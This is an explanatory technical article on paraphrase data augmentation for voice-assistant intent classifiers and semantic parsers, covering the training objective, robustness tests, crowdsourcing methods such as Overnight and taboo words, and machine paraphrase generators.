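# Paraphrase data augmentation for dialogue and language-understanding systems, and its effect on robustness

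## What paraphrase augmentation is and what robustness to wording means

Paraphrase augmentation is a way of training systems that act on requests in ordinary language, such as voice assistants, customer-service chatbots and question-answering interfaces to databases. Developers take example requests whose correct interpretation they already know, reword them, and add the reworded copies to the training data with the same interpretation attached. They do this because people phrase the same request in many ways, and any training set contains only a few of them. They hope to make the system robust to wording, meaning that its accuracy falls little or not at all when the wording of a request changes but its meaning does not.

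An *utterance* is one thing a user says or types to a system, such as "wake me up at five am this week", an example from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024). To act on it, an assistant needs the *intent*, which is the action the user wants, chosen from a fixed list (here "set alarm"). It also needs the *slots*, which are the details the action requires, each marked as a stretch of words in the utterance. The paper labels the example word by word, with "five am" as the time, "this week" as the date, and the other four words in no slot. Researchers call identifying the intent and slots natural language understanding. MASSIVE, a dataset of virtual-assistant requests in 51 languages, uses 60 intents and 55 types of slot (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022). The French version of the alarm request, which Amazon Science publishes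 with the dataset, has the same intent and the same two slots but entirely different words.

There are many ways to say the same thing in English alone. The table gives three rewordings that a system must treat the same as the original and one sentence that it must treat differently.

| Utterance | Intent | Time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| wake me up at five am this week | set alarm | five am | this week |
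| set an alarm for five am this week | set alarm | five am | this week |
| this week get me up at five in the morning | set alarm | five in the morning | this week |
| i need to be up at five am this week | set alarm | five am | this week |
| cancel the alarm for five am this week | delete alarm | five am | this week |

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two utterances ask for the same thing. The last row differs from the second by two words but asks for the opposite. The fourth row is grammatically a statement, not a command. Users do talk to devices this way. FitzGerald and colleagues mention "it's cold in here", which an assistant can treat as a request to turn up the heating.

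Here, a *paraphrase* is a rewording that keeps the meaning relevant to the task. Bhagat and Hovy note in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that strict logic requires exact equivalence of meaning, while linguistics accepts approximate equivalence, which is hard to define. Developers of assistants can avoid some of that difficulty by comparing intents and slots. Jolly, Falke and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Paraphrase Generation to Bootstrap Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, treat two utterances as paraphrases when they have the same intent and the same slots. By that standard, "wake me up" and "set an alarm" are paraphrases, even though people also set alarms for other reasons, such as remembering to check the oven.

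The test depends on the distinctions made in the list of intents. In one collection of assistant requests on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets, "turn off all alarms for tomorrow" has the intent "silence alarm" and "cancel my alarm for tomorrow morning" has the intent "delete alarm", though many speakers would use "turn off" and "cancel" interchangeably there. Qiang and colleagues give a case that is harder to settle. They paraphrase "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am", keep the alarm label, and count it as an error when the model answers with a calendar entry, although that answer looks defensible.

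The *seed sentence* is the original sentence, and the *generator* is whatever paraphrases it: crowd workers (as in the Overnight data-collection method), a rule that swaps synonyms, a trained model, or a large language model following a prompt.

### Intent classifiers and semantic parsers

An intent classifier picks one intent from a list, and a companion model marks the slots. A *semantic parser* produces a *logical form*, a formal statement of the utterance's meaning that a computer can execute. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, calls the logical form a program. For "What is the largest prime less than 10?" the program takes the set of primes, intersects it with the numbers below ten and returns the maximum, which is 7. For "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" the program calls the user's calendar software.

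For simple requests, the difference is mostly notation. In the format that *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing* (2022) applies to MASSIVE, the running example becomes `[IN:ALARM_SET [SL:TIME five am ] [SL:DATE this week ] ]`, which holds the same information as the table row. The difference matters when one request is nested inside another. A second set of requests on Hugging Face contains "remove alarm for 5 am tomorrow", whose logical form is a deletion containing a time lookup that identifies the alarm. A flat label such as "delete alarm" cannot represent the lookup. Language-model agents that call software tools perform much the same task as a semantic parser, since a tool call is an executable statement of the user's request.

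A parser's label is longer than an intent label, so paraphrasing can more easily make it wrong. A paraphrase that keeps the intent can still drop a condition or reverse a comparison, and the original logical form is then wrong for the new sentence.

### Where the practice came from

Paraphrase augmentation grew out of a shortage of labelled requests when a company adds a feature to its assistant. Jolly and colleagues at Amazon define a new feature as one or more intents, with their slots, that the system did not know before. Users have not yet had a chance to request it, and paying people to write and label examples is slow. *Multilingual Paraphrase Generation For Bootstrapping New Features in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Panda, Tirkaz and colleagues, 2021) describes this shortage as common in dialogue systems that change quickly. Jolly and colleagues simulated it by giving a model 100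 examples of a new intent alongside roughly 2,000 for each of six existing ones. They require the added paraphrases to differ from the seed examples, since otherwise augmentation only repeats the same data, and to remain sentences that a user might plausibly say. These requirements conflict, because the paraphrases most likely to be plausible are near copies of the seeds.

### The augmented training objective

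Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over labelled examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an utterance and $y$ is its correct interpretation. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives $y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Augmentation changes what the model reads and leaves the label alone. Write $q(x' \mid x)$ for the probability that the generator turns the seed $x$ into the paraphrase $x'$. With $n$ labelled examples, training then minimises

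$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(x' \mid x_i)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x')\big].$$

In words, this is the expected loss on a paraphrase $x'$ drawn from the generator's distribution $q$ and given its seed's label $y$, averaged over the labelled examples. Developers approximate the expectation by having the generator write a few paraphrases per seed, commonly between one and five, and training on the enlarged set. They normally keep the seeds too, which amounts to letting $q$ return the seed unchanged some of the time.

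The formula depends on $y$ remaining correct for $x'$. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) counts a transformation as valid only if everything that $q$ produces from $x$ has the same true label as $x$. Generators easily break this condition. In an augmented copy of MASSIVE on Hugging Face, "wake me up at nine am on friday" has become "wake me up at ten am on friday", but the label still gives the time as nine. Training on that pair rewards a model for predicting nine when the user asks for ten.

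Even when every label is right, the objective depends only on how the model does on wordings that $q$ produces. Suppose the generator returns the running example unchanged half the time, "set an alarm for five am this week" a quarter of the time, and "i need to be up at five am this week" a quarter of the time, and the model gives the correct interpretation a probability of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 on these sentences. The expected loss is then about 0.35, and most of it comes from the third sentence. If training raises 0.30 to 0.90, the loss drops to about 0.08. But this generator never produces "get me out of bed at five am this week", so $J$ is the same whether the model gives the right interpretation of that sentence a probability of 0.99 or 0.01.

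Xie and colleagues represent possible inputs as points in a graph, with a line joining two points when the generator can turn one into the other. Augmenting labelled examples extends each label only to the direct neighbours of the labelled point. In their fifteen-point illustration, four points have known labels without augmentation, seven with a simple augmentation, and nine with a more varied one.

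The picture is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model that learned a good deal of English before this training may well interpret "get me out of bed" correctly without ever having seen it in an alarm request. But that success would come from the earlier training and the network's ability to generalise, since nothing in the objective encourages it. Experiments are needed to measure how far the benefit extends beyond $q$, and whether they can detect the limit depends on the choice of test sentences.

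### Measuring robustness under four kinds of wording

The simplest measure of robustness to wording compares accuracy on original sentences with accuracy on rewordings of them. Qiang and colleagues use the performance drop rate, which is the share of the original accuracy lost after rewording. On MASSIVE, one classifier built on the language model BERT got 89.3% of intents right on the original sentences and 83.0% on paraphrases, a drop rate of about 7%. Slots are usually scored with F1, which combines the share of slots the model marked that are correct with the share of true slots it found.

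Accuracy can hide a model's sensitivity to wording. If rewording a hundred inputs makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) therefore measures the share of examples on which the prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. The paper studies whether models can decide if one sentence follows from another, but the same reasoning applies to dialogue and language-understanding systems. Accuracy still matters more to users, because an assistant that misunderstands every wording of a request is consistent but useless.

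Both measures depend on the meaning staying fixed, which does not always happen in test sets. For a held-out MASSIVE test, FitzGerald and colleagues had professional annotators paraphrase a sample of the English requests, and the paraphrases contained 49% more slots per utterance. A lower score on that test could reflect unfamiliar wording or longer requests with more to get wrong.

It matters just as much who wrote the test sentences. Four sources recur in this field.

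*Familiar wording* means test sentences from the same source as the unaugmented training data, which is the standard arrangement in benchmarks. A high score on these sentences shows that a model has learned how the source's writers phrase requests. It is little evidence that the model can handle other phrasings, because a model can do well by relying on habits those writers share.

*Same-generator wording* means new paraphrases from the generator that wrote the training paraphrases, made from seeds the model did not see in training. Models can score much lower on it than on familiar wording. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade eye disease from written clinical notes. Trained without paraphrases, the model scored 99.6% on notes in the standard wording and 83.0% on notes that the same language model had paraphrased.

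*Unseen-generator wording* means paraphrases from a generator that was not used in training. When Liu and colleagues had another company's language model write the paraphrases, the score was 78.1%. The sets of questions differed slightly between conditions, so the five-point gap between the two generators is approximate. The conditions are kept separate because a same-generator test draws its sentences from $q$, the distribution that augmented training optimises for, so a model can pass it by learning the verbs and sentence structures the generator uses most. A different generator produces some sentences that have no probability under $q$. The test is harder the more the second generator differs from the first, and two large language models trained on much the same web text may write more like each other than like a person in a hurry.

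*Real-user wording* means sentences that people produced to get something done, without a seed sentence to rephrase. Every paraphraser, human or machine, starts from someone else's sentence, and traces of it tend to survive. *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* (Herzig and Berant, 2019) contrasts a crowd worker's "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" with the natural question "What is the longest river in California?" A model can therefore handle paraphrases from several generators and still fail on the way people actually ask. Live traffic also brings difficulties other than new phrasings, and *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (2020) lists noisy and irrelevant utterances among them. Real users choose what to ask for as well as how to ask, so a drop in accuracy on their sentences measures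 the effect of wording alone only if the experimenter holds the mix of requests constant.

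## Collecting paraphrases from people

A new feature has no users to learn from, so Wang, Berant and Liang started from what the system could do. Software first generates logical forms, each with a clumsy English rendering, and people then reword the renderings naturally. Workers never need to see the logical forms, because each rendering is already paired with the one that serves as its label.

### The Overnight procedure

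The method in Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, starts with a database and a developer, who spends about half an hour writing a *seed lexicon*. This gives an English phrase for each type of thing and each property in the database. For a database of publications, two entries are:

- `article → TypeNP[article]`
- `publication date → RelNP[publicationDate]`

The words stand on the left of each arrow. On the right is a grammatical category (a kind of thing, or a property) with a fragment of logical form in brackets. A general grammar, the same for every database, then combines the entries. The example needs two of its rules:

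- `TypeNP[x] → NP[type.x]`
- `NP[x] that has the largest RelNP[r] → NP[argmax(x, r)]`

The first rule turns "article" into a noun phrase that stands for the set of all articles, `type.article`. The second takes any noun phrase and any property, joins their words with "that has the largest", and builds the matching logical form. Together they produce "article that has the largest publication date" paired with `argmax(type.article, publicationDate)`, which returns the articles with the latest date. A stiff, rule-generated phrase like this is called a *canonical utterance*. The grammar keeps all nouns singular and omits "the" and "a", but most workers understood the results.

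A type check removes nonsense such as "article that cites 2004", and a limit on nesting keeps the sentences readable. That leaves a few hundred pairs per subject area, which together use every rule in the grammar. Collections of naturally occurring questions may lack this coverage. Wang and colleagues point out that WebQuestions, a widely used set, contains no question with a numeric answer, so a parser trained on it cannot learn to give one.

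The canonical utterances then went to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed four of them, and the worker reworded each one or marked it as incomprehensible. Ten workers saw each canonical utterance. In the paper's example, "article that has the largest publication date" becomes "what is the newest published article?", and the labelled training example is that question with the logical form the grammar had already built:

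| Utterance | Logical form |
|---|---|
| what is the newest published article? | `argmax(type.article, publicationDate)` |

The workers sent back 18,032 responses for seven subject areas. Wang and colleagues merged duplicates and deleted any sentence that workers had written for two different canonical utterances, since its label would be ambiguous. This left 12,602 examples. They added an eighth area, recipes, on the day they submitted the paper. They began the lexicon at midnight, collected paraphrases overnight, and in the morning trained a parser that answered 70.8% of test questions correctly. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) reports 13,682 examples in the full dataset, and *Unsupervised Dual Paraphrasing for Two-stage Semantic Parsing* (2020) reports about eight paraphrases for each canonical utterance.

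The parser itself works by paraphrase, generating candidate logical forms with their canonical utterances and choosing the one whose canonical utterance best matches the user's sentence. Its accuracy averaged 58.8% across the eight areas. This fell to 36.8% when Wang and colleagues removed the features learned from the workers' word choices and left the parser with a general-purpose paraphrase dictionary. Removing the dictionary instead lowered accuracy by only two points, so most of the parser's information about wording came from the workers.

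Canonical utterances can be arbitrarily long, so nobody can pay for paraphrases of all of them. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that paraphrasing short ones is enough, because the pieces of logic that people compress into one word, as when "parent of alice whose gender is female" becomes "mother of alice", should be small. To test this, they sorted calendar requests by how many noun phrases the grammar had embedded in them. A parser trained only on requests with no embedding got 22.9% of one-embedding requests right, against 85.8% when its training included that level. At two embeddings, a parser trained on the two lower levels got 28.1% right, against 47.5% with all three. The gap shrank from 63 points to 19, consistent with the hypothesis, but partly because even the parser trained on all three levels failed on more than half of the two-embedding requests.

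The parser also did worse on questions written outside the procedure. It scored 46.3% on calendar questions that other workers made up freely, compared with 74.4% on held-out paraphrases. Herzig and Berant later found a large drop on two other sets of questions.

### Why workers stay close to the sentence they see

In psychology, *priming* is the effect of something a person has seen on their next response. *Dynamic Word Recommendation to Obtain Diverse Crowdsourced Paraphrases of User Utterances* (Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of people completing a word that begins with "str". Those who have recently read "strong" are more likely to write it than "street". Similarly, when workers have just read a seed sentence, its words come to mind most easily.

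Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, varied one part of the task at a time and collected 200 paraphrases under each of 13 conditions. They judged the correctness of every paraphrase by hand and measured diversity with PINC, a score that rises with the share of short word sequences in a paraphrase that are not in the original sentence. When the instructions showed two sample paraphrases that changed both words and structure, 74% of the workers' paraphrases were correct and PINC was 68. When the samples changed only words, 90% were correct and PINC was 55.

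Changing the bonus had much less effect. The standard task paid workers a bonus for matching another worker's sentence. Paying it for novelty instead raised PINC from 68 to 69, and removing it lowered PINC to 66. Workers who see a narrow example write narrow paraphrases, but they also make fewer mistakes, because a small change is less likely to introduce an error.

### Vocabulary size and tree edit distance

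Two other measures describe the diversity of a whole collection. *Vocabulary size* is the number of distinct words in it. *Mean tree edit distance* measures variety of sentence structure. A parser represents each sentence as a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into a sentence. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes (labelled points) that one must add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. The mean is the average distance over all pairs of sentences with the same intent. In *Crowdsourcing syntactically diverse paraphrases with diversity-aware prompts and workflows*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues first remove the words from the trees, so that the distance reflects only structure.

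The table starts from the sentence "set an alarm" and adds one more sentence to make a collection of two.

| Second sentence | Vocabulary size of the pair | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| create an alarm | 4 | 0 |
| can you set an alarm | 5 | 4 |
| cancel an alarm | 4 | 0 |

"Create an alarm" has the same structure as the original, so its distance is zero. For "can you set an alarm", the top of the tree changes from a command to a question, and the tree gains three nodes, for "can", "you" and the noun phrase that holds "you".

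Vocabulary size doesn't measure sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues collected "On Mondays and Wednesdays, can I take 280?" as a rewording of "Can I take 280 on Mondays and Wednesdays?", which adds no new word. Vocabulary also grows with the size of the collection, and a misspelling counts as a new word. Tree edit distance doesn't measure word choice, so it can stay at zero however many synonyms a worker substitutes. It also tends to grow with sentence length, and Ramírez and colleagues warn that parsing software can mistake a typing error for a new structure. Neither measure detects a change in meaning, as the last row of the table shows. "Cancel an alarm" scores as well as "create an alarm", so a careless worker can raise either score by changing the meaning.

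### Several versions, chains and suggestions

The simplest way to reduce duplicates is to ask each worker for more than one paraphrase, since people rarely repeat themselves within a task. Jiang and colleagues found that 99% of sentences were distinct when each worker wrote two paraphrases, compared with 96% when each wrote one. PINC, which measures how much the wording differs from the seed sentence, did not differ significantly between the two.

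Chaining uses one worker's paraphrases as seeds for other workers. Negri, Mehdad and colleagues (2012) did this in *Chinese Whispers*, so that the wording moved further from the original at each step, but chaining also changes the meaning. In Jiang and colleagues' chained condition, PINC, a measure of wording change, rose from 68 to 74, while correctness fell from 74% to 68%.

*Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) adds a check on which sentences become seeds for the next round of paraphrasing. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for an intent, and picks out the sentences furthest from the average, which are either mistakes or unusual but valid wordings. Workers discard the mistakes and compare each remaining sentence with the most similar one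 from another intent. The sentence becomes a seed only if it is still closer to its own intent.

Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues (2020) tried to make use of priming by showing workers up to ten alternative words beside the seed sentence. Their software found these words by matching earlier paraphrases with the seed and adding words of similar meaning. It ranked words lower if workers repeatedly saw them but never used them. The researchers compared five methods, collecting 1,200 paraphrases of 40 seed sentences with each. The table shows four of these methods, and its last column gives the average accuracy of intent classifiers trained on the correct paraphrases from each one.

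| Instruction to workers | Correct paraphrases | Vocabulary size | Seconds per paraphrase | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the seed | 78% | 1,647 | 47 | 61.9% |
| Reword an earlier paraphrase (chaining) | 69% | 1,622 | 41 | 58.2% |
| Reword, with suggested words | 81% | 2,064 | 35 | 83.5% |
| Reword without the commonest words so far | 64% | 1,682 | 65 | 77.1% |

Suggested words look best in every column, but the accuracy figures are hard to compare because the researchers tested each classifier on the sentences collected by the other methods. The classifier trained on plain rewordings had to handle the varied sentences from the suggestion method, while the classifier trained on those varied sentences did not. Its easier test probably accounts for some of the 22-point gap.

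Ramírez and colleagues applied the same idea to sentence structure. Some workers saw sample sentences with rare structures to imitate, and others saw common structures to avoid. Both instructions raised the mean tree edit distance of the new sentences from about 12 to more than 15, but they also made the task harder. Among workers told to avoid common structures, 67% abandoned the task, compared with at most 47% under ordinary instructions. Only 53% of their paraphrases were valid, compared with 67% under ordinary instructions.

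### Taboo words

A blunter way to get workers to depart from the seed sentence is to ban words. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, borrowed the idea from an online game in which players label images and may not reuse earlier players' labels. Full sentences seldom repeat exactly, so they banned individual words instead of whole sentences, with a separate list for each intent.

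The first round has no banned words. The researchers then train a simple classifier, a linear support vector machine, on everything collected so far. It learns a weight for every word under each intent and chooses the intent with the highest total weight for the words in a sentence, so a high weight means that the word strongly indicates the intent. The three highest-weighted words for each intent, leaving out rare ones, become taboo in round two. The task page lists them and rejects any sentence that contains one. After round two, the researchers retrain the classifier and ban three more words for each intent.

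For the intent of asking for a bank's routing number, the first banned words were "routing", "number" and "help". Workers then wrote "what is my bank's rtn" and "what is the first set of numbers on the bottom of my check". After "rtn", "identifier" and "route" were also banned, one worker wrote "what are my banks aba digits". The type of word banned also affects how much the sentence changes. In a demonstration using the question "What is the capital of Florida?", banning "florida" produced "the sunshine state" in an otherwise familiar sentence, while banning "what" forced workers to rebuild the sentence, as in "tell me the name of florida's capital".

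The main experiment used ten banking intents with three seed sentences each. Workers wrote five paraphrases per seed, in three rounds. Larson and colleagues compared three collections of about 6,000 sentences that shared the first round. In the plain collection, workers kept rewording the original seeds. The second used the outlier-based seeds from the 2019 paper, and the third used taboo words. A fourth, mixed collection was a random sample of the same size drawn from the other three. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on each collection and tested on each, averaged over ten random splits. All test sentences came from rounds two and three.

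| Tested on | Trained on plain | Trained on outlier-seeded | Trained on taboo | Trained on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Outlier-seeded | 83.2 | 98.4 | 89.7 | 98.8 |
| Taboo | 83.6 | 80.9 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Mixed | 88.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 98.5 |

The classifier trained on the plain collection made almost no mistakes on familiar wording but misclassified about one in six sentences of the other two kinds. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this weakness. The classifier trained on the taboo collection still scored 99.0% on plain sentences, so the added diversity barely reduced accuracy there.

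Training on paraphrases collected with taboo words raised accuracy on the outlier-seeded test from 83.2% to 89.7%. This is the fairest evidence for taboo words, because the test sentences were collected another way. The gain was a little under half of the way to the 98.4% reached by a classifier trained on outlier-seeded paraphrases.

The reverse transfer failed, as training on outlier-seeded sentences gave 80.9% accuracy on taboo sentences, slightly below the 83.6% from plain training. The mixed collection did best overall, but it contained examples of every kind of wording in the test, so its scores show the value of coverage rather than an ability to handle new wording. The high scores on the diagonal also overstate the models' ability, because training and test sentences often reword the same seeds.

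Much of the plain classifier's robustness came from BERT's earlier training on general text. A support vector machine trained on the plain collection got only 58.9% of the taboo sentences right, though this test is especially hard for it because the researchers used the same type of model to choose which words to ban. For slot filling, taboo training had only a small benefit on differently collected sentences. F1 on outlier-seeded sentences changed by +1.4 points for restaurant bookings, +2.8 for flights and −1.6 for money transfers, on collections of only 500 to 650 sentences.

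Larson and colleagues also had workers reword test sentences from existing datasets without using banned words. With two banned words per intent, BERT's accuracy fell by a median of 9 points. It fell from 88.2% to 55.0% on ATIS, a set of flight requests, but only from 96.9% to 94.9% on Snips, a set of voice-assistant commands. The researchers checked that the sentences were valid, but not that anyone would say them. One worker who couldn't use "tires" or "change" wrote "when do i need new shoes on my car?" The researchers suggest that two banned words may be enough, because longer lists sometimes led to stranger sentences.

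In these reworded test sets, vocabulary usually grew with the number of banned words, in one case from 946 words to 1,345. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) reports that the banking collections had 946 distinct words and a mean tree edit distance of 13.7 without bans, and 1,487 words and 15.5 with them. These figures may be unreliable, because it lists 5,999 sentences for the taboo collection, which is the size of the outlier-seeded collection in the original paper, and its figure of 946 matches the vocabulary of the separate test set above.

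### What workers get wrong, and what a paraphrase costs

For *A Study of Incorrect Paraphrases in Crowdsourced User Utterances* (2019), Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues collected 6,000 paraphrases of 40 requests and labelled any errors. Only 61% of the paraphrases were correct. The table gives an example of each main kind of error.

| Error | Seed | Worker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home | Tell me about the far from airport to home |
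| Grammar | Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home | How much for taxi from airport to home |
| Meaning | Is the TV in the house off? | Can you turn off the TV in the house if it's on? |
| Answering the request | Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home | Airport to home is $50 |
| Cheating | I want reviews for McDonald at Kensington st. | I want reviegws for McDonald at Kensington st. |

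A few workers also translated the seed into another language. Real users misspell words and drop articles, so a sentence with a grammar mistake can still be useful training data if its label is correct, but a change of meaning makes the label wrong. The effect of some errors depends on the system. "Are the office alarms working?" has the opposite yes-or-no answer to "Are the burglar alarms in the office malfunctioning?", but this does no harm if the assistant replies with a full sentence.

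This helps explain why error rates differ so widely between studies. Wang and colleagues checked 20 Overnight examples in each of seven areas and found 17% inaccurate. Some of the errors came from their own canonical utterances. For example, "player that has the least number of team" led a worker to write about the lowest jersey number. Larson and colleagues (2019) found only 51 errors in a set of at most 2,250 short banking questions, where a sentence only had to keep its intent.

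Errors also cluster in a few workers and seeds. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 7% of workers wrote a quarter of the incorrect paraphrases, and the best 30% made no mistakes. Two seeds accounted for 22% of the errors. One was "Which is easier out of EECS 378 and EECS 280?", which workers turned into a yes-or-no question about one course. Screening workers and rewriting confusing seeds can therefore remove many errors with little effort.

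Pay is typically three to five cents per paraphrase. Jiang and colleagues paid five cents plus bonuses, and their study cost about 7.5 cents per sentence, including initial testing. Larson and colleagues (2020) also paid five cents. Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues (2020) paid ten cents for three, but fees and a second group of workers to check the results brought the total to about $402 for 6,000 paraphrases. Only 4,488 were correct, so each usable one cost about nine cents.

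Instructions that increase diversity make each correct paraphrase more expensive. In the same study, workers under the word ban produced 770 correct paraphrases, compared with 935 from the plain task, so at equal pay each correct sentence cost about 21% more. It also took longer to write. Ramírez and colleagues paid 15 cents for three paraphrases, or about 7 cents per valid sentence with ordinary instructions and 9 cents when workers had to avoid common structures. Cegin and colleagues replaced the workers in the taboo-word study with ChatGPT at roughly 1/600 of the price.

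## Generating paraphrases by machine

Developers have used four kinds of paraphrase generator in place of crowd workers. Word substitution replaces words in the seed sentence with others of similar meaning. Back-translation translates the sentence into another language and back. Trained rewriters are neural networks that learn to reword sentences from examples. Prompted language models such as ChatGPT, the newest kind, follow a written instruction to paraphrase. The table gives invented examples of a typical success and a typical failure for each kind, using the seed sentence "wake me up at five am this week".

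| Generator | Input | Useful output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | the sentence and a paraphrase dictionary | get me up at five am this week | stir me up at five am this week |
| Back-translation | the sentence | wake me up at five in the morning this week | wake me up at five o'clock this week |
| Trained rewriter | the sentence | can you wake me up at five am this week | what is the best way to wake up at five am |
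| Trained generator that starts from the label | "set alarm", time "five am", date "this week" | this week set an alarm for five am | set an alarm for this week |
| Prompted language model | the sentence and an instruction | i need to be up at five am this week | kindly ensure that i am awake by five am this week |

### Word substitution and back-translation

A substitution program looks up words or short phrases in a dictionary of paraphrases and replaces them with one of the entries. It needs no training on the task. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the slot labels are easy to carry over, but the output has the same structure as the seed. Because the dictionary lists every sense of a word, the program can also choose a paraphrase that doesn't fit the context, such as changing "wake me up" to "stir me up".

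A common recipe called EDA adds three cruder edits: inserting, swapping and deleting words at random (Inoshita, 2026, *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*). Deletion can reverse a label, for example by removing a "not" (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*).

Later programs used BERT instead of a dictionary. They hide a word, and BERT predicts words that fit the gap. This avoids awkward substitutions such as "stir me up" for "wake me up", but it can still change the meaning. In "wake me up at five am", BERT could replace "five" with "six", which fits equally well but changes the requested time. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, checked a tenth of their generated sentences by hand. Between 95% and 97% of those with swapped or inserted words were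 valid, and most of the errors involved wrong names.

Back-translation changes more of the sentence, because the system translating back into English doesn't receive the original. One system might translate the alarm request as "Weck mich diese Woche um fünf Uhr morgens", and another might translate that as "wake me up at five in the morning this week". If the German omits "morgens", the English translation may contain only "five o'clock", which could mean the afternoon.

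Good translation systems have the opposite problem of often returning the original sentence. In the same hand check, 98–99% of back-translations were valid, but about 80% were duplicates. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, translated Reddit comments through ten languages per system to get enough different versions. The table gives two of their measurements. Word difference is the share of the two sentences' words that appear in only one of them. Similarity of meaning compares numerical representations of the sentences and is 1 when these match.

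| Generator | Word difference | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Back-translation with MarianMT, a family of open models | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 prompted for one paraphrase at a time | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The prompted paraphrases changed as many words as the weaker translation models did and kept much more of the meaning. But the measure of meaning is sensitive to wording, so DeepL's smaller changes may explain some of the gap between DeepL and the prompted paraphrases.

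Cegin and colleagues also estimated that writing 15 new sentences for each of 100 seeds per label cost about $0.30 with BERT word substitution, $3 with back-translation and $5 with a language model. The language model's paraphrases produced better classifiers mainly when there were only 5 to 20 seeds per label.

### Trained rewriters

A sequence-to-sequence network reads one sentence and writes another, a word at a time. To learn paraphrasing, it needs many pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The largest public collections of such pairs consist of questions, such as the duplicate questions on Quora. Jolly and colleagues found that models trained on these collections wrote very unnatural requests to an assistant.

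Syntax-controlled rewriters take a second input that fixes the structure of the output, such as a sample sentence to imitate or a new order for the parts of the original. For example, a developer can ask for a question that opens with the date and get "this week, can you wake me up at five am". This adds variety of structure, which word substitution does not provide. But a rewriter given a structure that doesn't suit the sentence may produce nonsense or change the meaning.

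Jolly and colleagues trained a paraphrase generator without paraphrase pairs. They defined paraphrases as requests with the same intent and slots, and their generator learns to write a request from its intent and slots. It trains on the labelled requests that the assistant's developers already have.

Write $i$ for the intent, $s$ for the slots with their values, and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the words of the utterance. The generator models

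$$p(u \mid i, s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(u_j \mid u_1, \dots, u_{j-1}, i, s).$$

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the words so far and the label. For the alarm request, the input is the intent "set alarm", the time "five am" and the date "this week". The network can also copy words from its input, which helps with film titles and names.

The generator is trained on the large dataset for existing features and the few seed examples for the new one. If the assistant already handles reminders, the training data includes many ways to phrase a time, which the generator can reuse for alarms. A generator trained on just 100 alarm requests would have only their phrasings to reuse.

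### How Jolly and colleagues sampled varied utterances

A generator's most likely sentence is usually close to one in its training data, so Jolly and colleagues compared ways of getting less predictable sentences. Beam search, the conventional generation method, keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete ones, which tend to resemble each other.

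Random sampling draws each word according to its probability. If the network gives word $t$ the score $z_t$, then

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/\alpha)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. Suppose the candidates for the first word are "wake", "set" and "get", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "wake" has a probability of 67% and "get" has 9%. At a temperature of 2, these become 51% and 19%. The researchers used a temperature of 2 and drew only from the three highest-scoring words, to keep out the strangest choices.

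They also shuffled the slots. The generator learns from labels whose slots are in the same order as in the utterance, so putting the date before the time tends to produce a sentence such as "this week set an alarm for five am". Shuffling sometimes makes the generator drop a slot, so they kept only sentences that contained at least one word from every slot value. This check can miss a partly dropped value. For example, "set an alarm for five this week" passes even though "am" is missing.

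Shuffling the slots could improve a sentence or ruin it. From "i'm looking for a table at a pasta restaurant in serbia", one order of slots produced "i'm looking for a restaurant that serves pasta in serbia" and another produced "book a pasta in serbia restaurant". A program labeled the slots in each new sentence by matching its words with the seed's words by spelling and copying the labels from the seed.

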